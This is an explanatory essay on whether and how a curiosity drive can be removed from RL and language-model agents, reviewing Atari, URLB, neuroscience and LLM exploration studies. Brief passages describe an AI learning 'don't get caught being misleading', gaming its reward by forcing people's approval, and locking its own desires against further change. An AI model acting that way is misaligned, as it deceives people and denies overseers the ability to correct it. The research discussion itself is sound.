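Designers can reduce the bonus gradually instead of removing it all at once. Byrnes has said that if you wanted to build a humanlike AI and cared only about its capabilities, you would give it innate boredom during "childhood" and let that fade to zero as the AI learned better strategies for the same purpose. He regards boredom and curiosity as two aspects of the same thing. *Reinforcement Learning with World Model* (Liu, Gu and Liu, 2020) describes an agent that receives a bonus for prediction error. The weight of the bonus falls to zero during training so that the agent explores early and concentrates on its score later.

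In their comparison on 61 Atari games, Chen and colleagues included an RND bonus whose weight fell linearly to a preset minimum and stayed there. They report that this did better overall than a fixed bonus. Of the 60 games with listed average scores, the shrinking bonus beat ordinary RND in 33 and lost to it in 25.

However, the agents with the shrinking bonus also had their task rewards rescaled, and the agents with ordinary RND did not. The shrinking bonus scored higher than a fixed bonus with the same rescaling in 29 games and lower in 28. Most of its advantage over ordinary RND may therefore come from the rescaling rather than the timing.

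The schedule also seems to do little harm in games that are hard to explore, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the games where RND helps, agents with the shrinking bonus had an average score of 383.83 relative to an agent without a bonus, almost the same as ordinary RND's 384.57. Both confidence intervals are very wide. Nearly all of both averages comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where ordinary RND scored 11,400 times as much as the agent without a bonus, which alone adds 380 to an average across 30 games.

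The median, which is less sensitive to a single game, was worse for the shrinking bonus (1.04) than for ordinary RND (1.22). The rescaling probably explains this difference too, because a fixed bonus with rescaled task rewards had a median of 1.05.

The effect of a schedule varied greatly between games. All the agents with a bonus in this table had rescaled task rewards:

| Game | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Shrinking bonus | Bonus adjusted by EIPO |
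|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| *Elevator Action* | 45,704 | 12,121 | 19,251 | 48,303 |
| *Road Runner* | 45,923 | 58,778 | 44,684 | 58,708 |
| *Carnival* | 5,019 | 4,513 | 4,791 | 5,534 |

A schedule based only on elapsed time doesn't account for how much the agent has learned. Suppose a curious key robot has a 1 percent chance of finding the key on each search in one building and a 0.1 percent chance in another. After 300 searches, the chance that it has found the key at least once is 95 percent in the first building but only 26 percent in the second. Ending the bonus then would be reasonable in the first building but much too early in the second.

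EIPO adjusts the balance between curiosity and task reward during training, which in effect gives each game its own schedule. A randomly chosen EIPO run had a 59 percent chance of beating a randomly chosen run with the steadily shrinking bonus. Unlike that bonus, EIPO can also bring curiosity back late in training, as it did in *Carnival*. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good schedule has to depend on the game. They may be right, but EIPO also trains a second policy, which may account for some of its advantage.

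These results don't establish that the bonus can safely reach zero. When Forbes and colleagues phased out the bonus completely in *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agents' scores collapsed. Chen and colleagues' agents did nearly as well with a shrinking bonus as with a fixed one. Their schedule allows a minimum weight above zero, and even a small remaining bonus might have kept the agents' skills from decaying. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

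### Training on curiosity alone, then on a task

Designers can also divide training into two phases, with only an intrinsic reward in the first and only the task reward in the second. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, tested how the length of the first phase affects learning in the second. Their benchmark has three simulated bodies, which are a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, and four tasks for each. The experiment worked as follows:

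1. An agent controlled one of the bodies for up to 2 million steps and received only an intrinsic reward. The researchers compared eight such rewards, including RND, the intrinsic curiosity module and disagreement between models.
2. They saved copies of the agent after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps.
3. Each copy then had 100,000 steps to learn a task, such as running or jumping, from the task reward alone.
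4. They compared its score with that of an agent that had trained on the task reward for 2 million steps.

Laskin and colleagues expected agents with a longer first phase to learn their tasks faster, but in 9 of 18 experiments a longer first phase did not help or made the agents worse. They call this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods they tested. Each experiment covered one family of intrinsic rewards, one body, and one type of input, either camera images or exact positions. The best methods reached only 40 to 70 percent of the fully trained agent's score.

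When agents received exact positions, those that skipped the first phase and started from random weights did about as well as most of the others. The first phase helped more when agents had to work from images. Much of the benefit of curiosity therefore probably came from learning to interpret what they saw, an ability they could keep without continuing to value novelty.

This experiment comes closer to Byrnes's proposal than most, because the agents had to learn something new after losing their curiosity reward. But they had not yet mastered any task when they lost it. No group kept the curiosity reward during the second phase, so we can't tell whether the agents would have learned faster with it.

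Preferences left over from the first phase are one possible reason why more curiosity might make later learning worse. At the start of the second phase, the agents discarded their recorded experience but kept their policy and value function, which had learned to predict curiosity rewards. Agents might have more to unlearn after a longer first phase.

Another possibility is a loss of plasticity, a decline in a neural network's ability to learn new things after long training. A related idea is that networks have critical periods, early stages of training whose effects later training can't fully reverse. Either would make late removal harder. A network that had lost plasticity would be slower both to learn new tasks and to stop seeking novelty.

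Laskin and colleagues did not test these explanations. A researcher could separate them by keeping the part of the network that interprets images and replacing the value function with a new one. If the agent then learned its task quickly, leftover values would probably have been the problem, but if it still learned slowly, the problem would more likely be in the rest of the network. Laskin and colleagues suggest that better methods of switching to the task might solve part of the problem.

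They also warn that agents trained for a long time without task reward may develop behaviour that conflicts with what people intend, and could accidentally harm themselves or their surroundings. A longer first phase could make this worse, though the benchmark measured only task scores.

### Does what a network learns first last longest?

A recent experiment on language models suggests that early lessons don't always last longest, so a curiosity drive present from the start would not necessarily be especially hard to remove. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of text. They introduced safety measures at the start, after 20 percent of training or after 60 percent. They trained another model only on safe text.

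The measures included rewriting harmful passages to explain the dangers and adding examples of refusals to dangerous requests. In some runs the researchers also inserted a special tag into harmful text. A program could then use the model's predictions of this tag to discard unsafe continuations as the model wrote.

With ordinary text generation, the models were safest when the safety measures began after 20 or 60 percent of training. The researchers then trained the models further on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken safe behaviour. Starting the measures after about 20 percent gave the best protection in this test. But when the program used the tags to filter the models' writing, starting at the beginning worked best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general understanding of language before it can benefit from safety lessons, while the tags work better the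 longer a model has trained with them.

Models that started earlier also trained on more of the safety material, so the experiment doesn't completely separate timing from quantity. But more material did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing itself had some effect.

Sam and colleagues' results show that the best time to add something during training can depend on what you measure. They did not study curiosity or removal, but the best time to remove a curiosity drive might likewise depend on whether you measure performance on known tasks or the ability to learn new ones.

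### When should an agent's desires stop changing?

Designers have to choose when to end the curiosity bonus, and they may also want to choose when reward should stop changing what the agent wants. Byrnes discusses the second choice in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, where he compares learning from reward to a sculptor who shapes an agent's desires to match its reward function more and more closely.

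Too much sculpting leads to specification gaming, because every reward function has flaws and the agent's desires eventually fit those flaws too. For example, if the reward includes people's approval, the agent may learn to force people to approve. With too little sculpting, the agent keeps desires that further reward would have corrected, which leads to goal misgeneralization.

An agent trained too much on a prediction-error bonus learns to watch static, and one trained too little after the bonus ends keeps its taste for novelty. Designers therefore need to continue training for some time after removing the bonus so that the taste can fade. During that time, the agent also keeps learning from any flaws in its task reward.

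Stopping all changes to the agent's desires at a set time could work if the agent learned the right desires before the wrong ones. Engineers similarly stop training a model after it learns the simple, true pattern in its data and before it begins to memorise the noise. Byrnes doubts that desires develop in this order. His example is an AI that people reward for being honest. The designers want it to learn "don't be misleading", but "don't get caught being misleading" is no more complicated and is more directly connected to how people react. He expects the AI to learn the second rule first. In that case, its desires are not right at any early point, so freezing them then can't help.

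The same problem could arise with curiosity. The bonus rewards novelty from the first step, before the agent knows what any information is good for. The agent may well come to enjoy novelty for its own sake before it learns to seek useful information, the opposite of the order designers might hope for.

Byrnes thinks a better approach would prevent some changes and allow others. He believes human compassion works this way. People learn what compassion is from those around them, but they don't unlearn it when thinking about someone absent. Most people therefore don't gradually learn to betray absent friends whenever they can get away with it. For a curious agent, designers might let reward keep changing its desires about novelty while limiting changes that would teach it to cheat. They would need to tell the two kinds of desire apart, and Byrnes says he has no neat solution to the general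 problem.

Stopping early also makes the result depend on the order of the agent's experiences, which Byrnes calls path-dependence. Suppose two copies of the key robot train in the same building with the same rewards. In the first week, one comes across the flickering screen and the other finds a room full of old maps. If their desires stop changing then, one will want to watch screens and the other to read maps. With enough further training, their desires would probably have become more alike. Byrnes points out that even the random numbers used to start training could affect the outcome, making it hard to predict. He considers this a minor problem because it seems possible to make some guesses about the result. He worries more that an agent's concepts shift as it learns, so a fixed desire for something like "human flourishing" may become a desire for something its designers never intended.

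Path-dependence matters most if the agent prevents further changes to its desires, since its designers can then no longer choose when to remove the drive. Byrnes doesn't think this is inevitable, because many people are glad that their desires have changed over the decades.

An agent's desires may persist even if they can still change. Byrnes gives the example of people who are so afraid of spiders that just thinking of one sets off a strong bodily reaction. That reaction can sustain the fear, so thousands of encounters with harmless garden spiders may not weaken it. The key robot's reward for novelty, by contrast, comes only from the bonus code and stops when the code is removed. A more brain-like agent might produce some of the reward itself when it expects something new, in which case its curiosity could outlast the bonus even with unlimited further training.

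Byrnes thinks an agent might lose some capability if its desires stopped changing, depending on how much it relies on habit. An agent that plans ahead can use new facts to pursue old desires, but it needs reward to form new habits, which save it from working everything out again each time. If such habits are necessary, he thinks designers could probably keep the desires behind them too weak to override the ones that matter for safety. He expects that very powerful systems could work under these limits, but he has not tested this.

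### Do animals outgrow their curiosity?

Human development looks somewhat like a schedule for reducing curiosity. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) argues that our long, protected childhood gives us time to explore widely before we have to pursue practical goals. She sees a similar pattern in other animals, whose young often play and are drawn to new things. In experiments, young children sometimes explore more than adults do.

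The decline differs between kinds of exploration. *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* describes choices as becoming less random between childhood and adulthood, which lets people try many options while young and then settle on the best. It cites Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, as evidence. But it also describes novelty-seeking as higher in adolescence than at other ages, which would mean that attraction to novelty does not simply fall from birth.

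Studies of young children also disagree. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* describes experiments in which children could uncover new squares on a grid or return to squares whose rewards they already knew. Random exploration decreased from age four to age nine. In other studies, older children explored physical objects more broadly, while younger ones tended to repeat themselves.

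Even a clear decline would be weak evidence for Byrnes's suggestion, because the drive itself could be as strong as ever. Adults may explore less because less is new to them, just as an agent's bonus fades when it has seen everything nearby, or because they have less free time.

Experiments that switch off part of the brain are more direct. Several concern the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain. In *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022) trained four monkeys to look at patterns on a screen. When a monkey looked at certain familiar patterns, a picture it had never seen replaced them. When it looked at others, another familiar picture appeared. The monkey got the same amount of juice at the same time whatever it did.

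All four monkeys looked sooner at the patterns that led to new pictures. Many neurons in the zona incerta became active just before these eye movements. Weak electrical stimulation of the region made it easier for the monkeys to shift their gaze, and inactivating it made them seek novelty less.

The researchers also recorded dopamine neurons, many of which respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Most of these neurons did not distinguish patterns that led to new pictures from patterns that led to familiar ones. This suggests that the monkeys' brains handle this kind of novelty-seeking partly separately from ordinary reward. If so, monkeys may be more like agents that learn separate value functions for curiosity and the task than agents that learn from the sum of the two rewards. Removing curiosity without disturbing other motives should be easier in agents with separate value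 functions.

But dopamine may have a larger role in other kinds of novelty-seeking. *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons underlies aging-related decline* links ageing mice's declining interest in novelty to less active dopamine neurons.

Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues found that certain neurons in the mouse zona incerta are essential for the decision to investigate an object or another mouse (*A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior*, 2021). The review *Seeking motivation and reward* reports that some curiosity survived when researchers silenced pathways into or out of this region. Silencing the pathways reduced only the higher of the mice's two levels of information-seeking, and activating them increased only that level.

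This result is encouraging because it shows that at least some exploration can continue when a circuit for novelty-seeking is off. It doesn't show that the mice kept all their other abilities. Hormigo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior*, found that the region also carries signals about movement in general. Some of the change in the mice's behaviour might therefore reflect a change in how they move rather than how curious they are.

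Silencing the region might also affect learning. According to *The zona incerta in control of novelty* (2022), the region has strong connections to brain areas that control actions and to areas that learn the value of actions. These experiments mainly measured what the animals looked at or investigated. A fair test of Byrnes's suggestion would also need to measure whether an animal could still learn a difficult new skill with the circuit off, and how fast.

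Wanting something new is also different from acting on that desire. Ogasawara and colleagues found that another brain area, in the temporal lobe, is a prominent source of predictions about novelty, and that the zona incerta helps turn these predictions into eye movements. A monkey with an inactive zona incerta might therefore still expect and want the new picture but be less able to act on that desire. It would be like a key robot that no longer turns aside for doors but still places a high value on what might be behind them.

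## Do today's language-model agents have a curiosity drive to remove?

Most of the agents in the experiments so far began with random networks and no knowledge. An agent built on a language model begins with a network trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. People wrote much of that text after doing the exploring themselves. If the key robot ran on such a model, it would start its first search with the information that many buildings have a lost-property office and that cleaners sometimes keep logs.

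This weakens Byrnes's reason for including a curiosity drive. He thinks a young agent needs one because it can't yet tell which information is worth having, but a language model often can. Developers then train these models further by reinforcement learning, usually with a reward only at the end of an answer. A survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, found that two methods dominate this training: proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the Atari agents also used, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Neither needs a curiosity bonus. As far as outsiders know, most language models have never received one, though developers rarely publish every detail of their training.

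People who call a language model curious could mean that its training included a curiosity bonus, that it seeks information because doing so has worked before, or that its developers gave it a curious character. Removing curiosity would mean something different in each case.

### A bonus for surprising answers

*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds a curiosity bonus to the training of models that solve mathematics problems. In GRPO training, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program checks which are correct, and the model is trained to make answers that score above the group's average more likely. Models trained this way tend to settle too early on a few ways of reasoning.

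The researchers first tried counting how often the model had produced each kind of answer. To do this, they turned each answer into a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells. Most answers landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts could hardly tell one line of reasoning from another. They then used the model's own surprise at what it had written:

bonus = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and π(oₜ) is the probability the model gave to each token before writing it. The bonus is the logarithm of a standard measure called perplexity. It is 0.11 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gave every token a probability of 0.5.

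A model that received this bonus without limit could earn a lot by writing strange, wrong answers. Dai and colleagues therefore capped it:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × bonus)

Here r is the reward for correctness, ω is the bonus weight (called λ in earlier sections), α sets the scale of the bonus, and κ sets the cap. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with κ at 2 and both ω and α at 1. The bonus is then at most 0.5. With the bonus included, a correct answer earns 1.11 if the model was confident and 1.5 if it was surprised, while a wrong answer earns −0.89 if it was confident and −0.5 if it was surprised. Correct answers that surprised the model therefore earn the most and confident mistakes the least, and every correct answer still earns more than any wrong one.

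Their other bonus is for PPO, which also trains a value function to estimate how likely a half-written answer is to end up correct. The researchers trained several value functions on different samples of the model's answers and used the standard deviation of their estimates as the bonus. For example, estimates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give a bonus of 0.22, while four estimates of 0.5 give none. This bonus shrank steadily during training, as a count bonus would.

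They tested both on Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, using four sets of competition-style mathematics problems. The perplexity bonus raised the average score from 48.2 to 50.6. With PPO, using four value estimates raised the average from 46.5 to 48.5, but using two made almost no difference.

The result that bears most on Byrnes's suggestion comes from a comparison of schedules for the perplexity bonus:

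| Weight of the bonus during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.7 |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Stays high, then drops abruptly | 50.6 |

The constant and abrupt schedules were the same early in training. The abrupt schedule then removed the bonus, and its model scored higher than the one that kept the bonus. Removing the bonus this way is very close to what Byrnes proposes. The result was the opposite of what happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents' scores collapsed as their bonus disappeared, probably because a language model solves many of its practice problems even without the bonus, so the task reward maintains its skills.

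The differences are small, however. Two of the four test sets come from a competition with 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 points. All four sets also resemble the training problems. The experiment supports removing the bonus when the aim is to do well at a familiar kind of task, but it doesn't show how quickly the model would learn a new kind without the bonus.

*Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that encourages exploration by altering the model's internal activity during training, without a bonus. A small Qwen model scored 25.5 in mathematics after ordinary GRPO, 30.9 with the alterations in both training and testing, and 30.3 with them only in training. It therefore kept about nine-tenths of the gain without the alterations in testing.

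### Nonsense as a source of novelty

A prediction-error bonus can trap an agent in front of a noisy television, and a language model with a perplexity bonus can produce the noise itself. Yang and colleagues point out that such a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text, because such text is improbable. CDE caps this bonus, but below the cap a correct proof with a few bizarre phrases would still receive a larger reward than a plain one.

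Some methods instead measure the novelty of a whole line of reasoning. One of them estimates how often the model has reasoned in a similar way and penalises repetition. These measures are harder to inflate with odd words, but nobody has shown that they reliably identify new ideas. Another method penalises the model's confidence on hard problems and rewards it on easy ones. According to the survey, no study has compared these bonuses on the same benchmark.

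The survey also warns that most of these methods use fixed settings, which may not suit other tasks or later stages of training. Yang and colleagues suggest adjusting the balance between the bonus and the task reward during training, or training separate policies for exploring and for the task. Developers can also encourage exploration without changing the reward. For example, FR3E, a method inspired by Go-Explore, finds the places in an answer where the model was least certain what to write next and has it try again from there.

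In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to CDE, that its bonus measures the model's surprise at its own words. A model that is uncertain how to phrase a sentence earns a bonus without learning anything about the world. If they are right, a model trained this way may come to prefer unusual reasoning, but it is unlikely to develop the desire that worries Byrnes, to see how people behave in a fire.

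### Do language-model agents investigate what they find?

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that today's agents explore only by chance variation. They say a curious agent must predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and retain what it learns. For example, an agent studying a new material might list twenty hypotheses and test them in any order, whereas a curious agent would first run the experiment that best distinguishes between them.

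One objection is that a language model's predictions improve as observations build up in its context, the text it is currently processing. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this, but answer that the agent still chooses its actions for the sake of the task and loses the improvement when that text is removed. Seeking information for the sake of a task is instrumental information-seeking, which Byrnes wants to keep. Their argument is also based on how agents are designed, and where the relevant computation is hidden inside a network, they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity.

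Some agents investigate too little even when it would help them do the task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put the complete solution to each task in the agent's working folder, or offered it through a command described in the help text. They recorded whether the agent came across the solution and whether it then opened or used it.

| Type of task | Runs in which agents came across the solution | Runs in which they opened or used it |
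|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday phone and web apps (AppWorld) | Over 90% | At most 6% |

The figures may overstate how incurious the agents were, because an agent might leave a file called "solution" alone if using it looks like cheating. But that explanation fits some other findings poorly. When the researchers let one model reason for longer, it used 46 percent of the solutions it discovered on Terminal-Bench, up from 18 percent. Giving agents a text-editing tool made them less likely to use a solution, although it also made them better at repairing software. The researchers suspect that agents with the tool start editing at once instead of looking around.

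Longer reasoning led the model to investigate more without any reward for novelty, which is encouraging for Byrnes. Task training, though, can make a model investigate less. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of a model on AppWorld-style tasks and another on a broader mixture. The specialist succeeded more often on its first attempt, 44 percent of the time against 35 percent. But over ten attempts, it solved 66 percent of the tasks at least once, against 69 percent for the other copy, and it was less likely to try the planted solution. The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may investigate more.

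Developers can also program the software around the model to investigate. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a phone-operating agent predict a description of the next screen and compare it with the screen that appeared. When the mismatches for an app added up to more than a set threshold, the program looked up the app's documentation, source code and records of earlier use. This raised the success rate by six percentage points on average. Li, Tan and colleagues call the total a curiosity score, but the model receives no reward for it. Deleting the threshold rule would end the look-ups without changing the model's weights.

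### What do they do with no task to complete?

An agent that valued information for its own sake should explore when it is free to choose. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Players then took a surprise test on all six potions. The researchers compared 175 people, who got no extra pay or credit for learning recipes, with 50 runs of each of five language models.

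People guessed correctly 40 percent of the time while choosing their own potions, and 64 percent of the time in the test. They spread their choices widely and tended to practise the recipes in cycles. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game, but their scores dropped sharply in the test because they had kept brewing potions they already knew. A player who learns one recipe on turn 10 and repeats it to the end gets more than 90 percent of turns right but knows only one potion in six.

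Those two models behaved like agents that want to be right and have little interest in the other five recipes. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes, perhaps from curiosity or perhaps because games like this often end in a test. The result also depends on how much the models reason. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced the drop in the test. Molinaro and colleagues found similar differences between models and people when they changed the story and when they used a different game, but they acknowledge that newer models may behave differently.

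*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn without any reward, like Tolman's rats in the maze without food. The model first answered mathematics questions and trained on all its answers equally, with no check on whether they were correct. In a second phase, it trained with a reward for correct answers.

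| Model | Before training | After unrewarded phase | Reward throughout | Unrewarded phase, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |

The comparison with rats is loose, because a rat in an empty maze sees new corridors, while the model saw only its own answers. Training on those answers mostly strengthens what the model already tends to write, which helps if good answers are already more likely than bad ones. The researchers' proof assumes something like this. Some of the Llama model's large gain may also come from learning to present its answers in a form the grader accepts. The scores are the best that each model reached on the tests, so they overstate how well all the models did.

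The experiment still suggests why a curiosity bonus may matter less for a language model than for an agent that learns from scratch. Much of what the model needs is already in its weights, and even training that ignores correctness can bring some of it out.

### Could such an agent have a real curiosity drive?

Developers could build one. Learning-progress bonuses have been expensive because the program has to retrain its model of the world to find out what each observation taught it. A language model learns from its context without any retraining, and Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, used this to compute a reward for a separate exploring policy:

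1. The policy acts, and a frozen prediction model receives the record of everything that happened.
2. The program masks one observation in the record and asks the model to predict what came later.
3. It asks again with the observation restored.
4. The reward is the improvement in the predictions.

Suppose the key robot reads the cleaners' log and later finds the key in room 5. The model gives room 5 a probability of 1 with the log in its context and 1/8 with the log masked. Reading the log therefore earns 3 bits, the same as the information gain worked out earlier.

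The method has a flaw in a world where each situation depends on the one before. For example, if a lift moves up or down a floor at random, seeing it on the third floor helps the model predict where it will be a moment later. The robot is rewarded for the observation, although it has learned nothing new about how the lift works. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions can match the true information gain in every world of this kind.

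They also prove that their reward approaches the true information gain over a long series of actions if an action's outcome depends on hidden facts but not on the current situation. This is the case when a chemist chooses which sample to test next. Policies trained with this reward explored well in small simulated tasks. An agent that chose experiments for a better solar cell could therefore receive a genuine curiosity bonus with fairly little computation, and the earlier points about preferences that outlast their bonus would then apply to it.

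### Curiosity as a trained character

Some developers want their models to be curious. Anthropic introduced what it calls character training with Claude 3 in 2024, and the traits it hoped for included curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company now intends for Claude. The document is central to Claude's training, though Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

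Designers can't remove a trained character by setting a bonus weight to zero, because the character is part of the same network that does everything else. It might also affect only how the model talks, since a model can write that it loves learning and still ignore a file it has been given.

What models write about themselves has some connection to what they do. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, they offered each model two tasks and had it carry out the one it chose. When a model chose consistently, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other. Telling a model that its task was meaningless led to shorter and worse answers, though the models may only have been imitating how people write about dull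 work. Even so, training a model to show no interest in anything could similarly make its answers worse.

Researchers can alter a trait more directly with a persona vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this vector as the difference between a model's average internal activations in responses with the trait and in responses without it. If two of those activations average (3, 1) when the model writes curiously and (1, 1) when it doesn't, the vector is (2, 0). Subtracting some multiple of the vector from the activations while the model writes suppresses the trait. The weights don't change, so the trait returns when the subtraction stops.

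Developers can also add the vector during training, so the model already shows the trait and its weights need not change to produce it. When they remove the vector afterwards, the trait largely disappears. For curiosity, this would come close to what Byrnes wants, because the agent would behave curiously during training without having to learn to be curious. Nobody appears to have tried this with curiosity.

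How much suppressing a trait reduces a model's capability depends heavily on the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three ways of changing a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's honesty and compassion. The gentlest kept the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within about 3 points of normal. Another lowered the score by 16 points when it altered honesty, because it also intervened on text unrelated to honesty. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), an automatic method for making a smaller Llama model sound "educational" cut its accuracy from 66 to 25 percent.

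None of these experiments altered curiosity. The closest is *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), which raised and lowered openness, a broad personality trait that psychologists associate with curiosity. Its capability tests were also multiple-choice exams. A model can do well on these without looking anything up, so they could miss most of the harm from making an agent less inquisitive.

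### What removal would mean, and how to measure its cost

Removing a curiosity bonus from a language model means stopping the bonus partway through training, as Dai and colleagues did with no loss on mathematics. Removing a trained character means retraining the model or steering its internal activity, and how much capability this would lose is unknown. Information-seeking that serves the task can't be switched off separately, and designers should want to keep it. When Engländer and colleagues told agents to explore before acting, the agents scored about 2.6 points higher on average even on ordinary tasks with no planted solution.

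An experiment could measure the cost as follows:

1. Researchers train an agent on software tasks with a bonus for learning about its surroundings, and save copies at several stages.
2. From each stage, they train two copies further on the same tasks for the same number of steps. One keeps the bonus and the other has its weight set to zero. Another agent trains without a bonus from the start.
3. All the agents then learn to use invented software, with commands and rules that appear in no human text. The researchers count how many attempts each needs to reach a 60 percent success rate.
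4. Each new task includes a file that would help and another that is novel but useless. The agent knows which is which, and opening either one uses up some of its limited number of steps.

The software is invented because a language model might succeed with real software from memory, which would hide the loss of the drive. The useless file tests for terminal curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a related check of whether an agent stops preferring the more informative of two equally useful actions when the curiosity signal is gone.

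To study a curious character, the researchers could repeat the last two steps with the trait suppressed. They would also need a control copy with its internal activity shifted by the same amount in a random direction. If both copies got equally worse, the damage would come from the steering itself rather than the loss of curiosity.

Small differences would take many trials to detect. Distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 55 percent one takes about 1,500 attempts by each agent. The whole training would also have to run several times, because two agents trained the same way can turn out differently.

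If the agent without its bonus learned the new software as fast as its twin, opened the helpful files and ignored the useless ones, Byrnes would be right about that agent. If it ignored both kinds of file and learned more slowly, removing the bonus would also have removed useful habits. If it kept opening the useless files, its curiosity would have persisted without the reward that created it.
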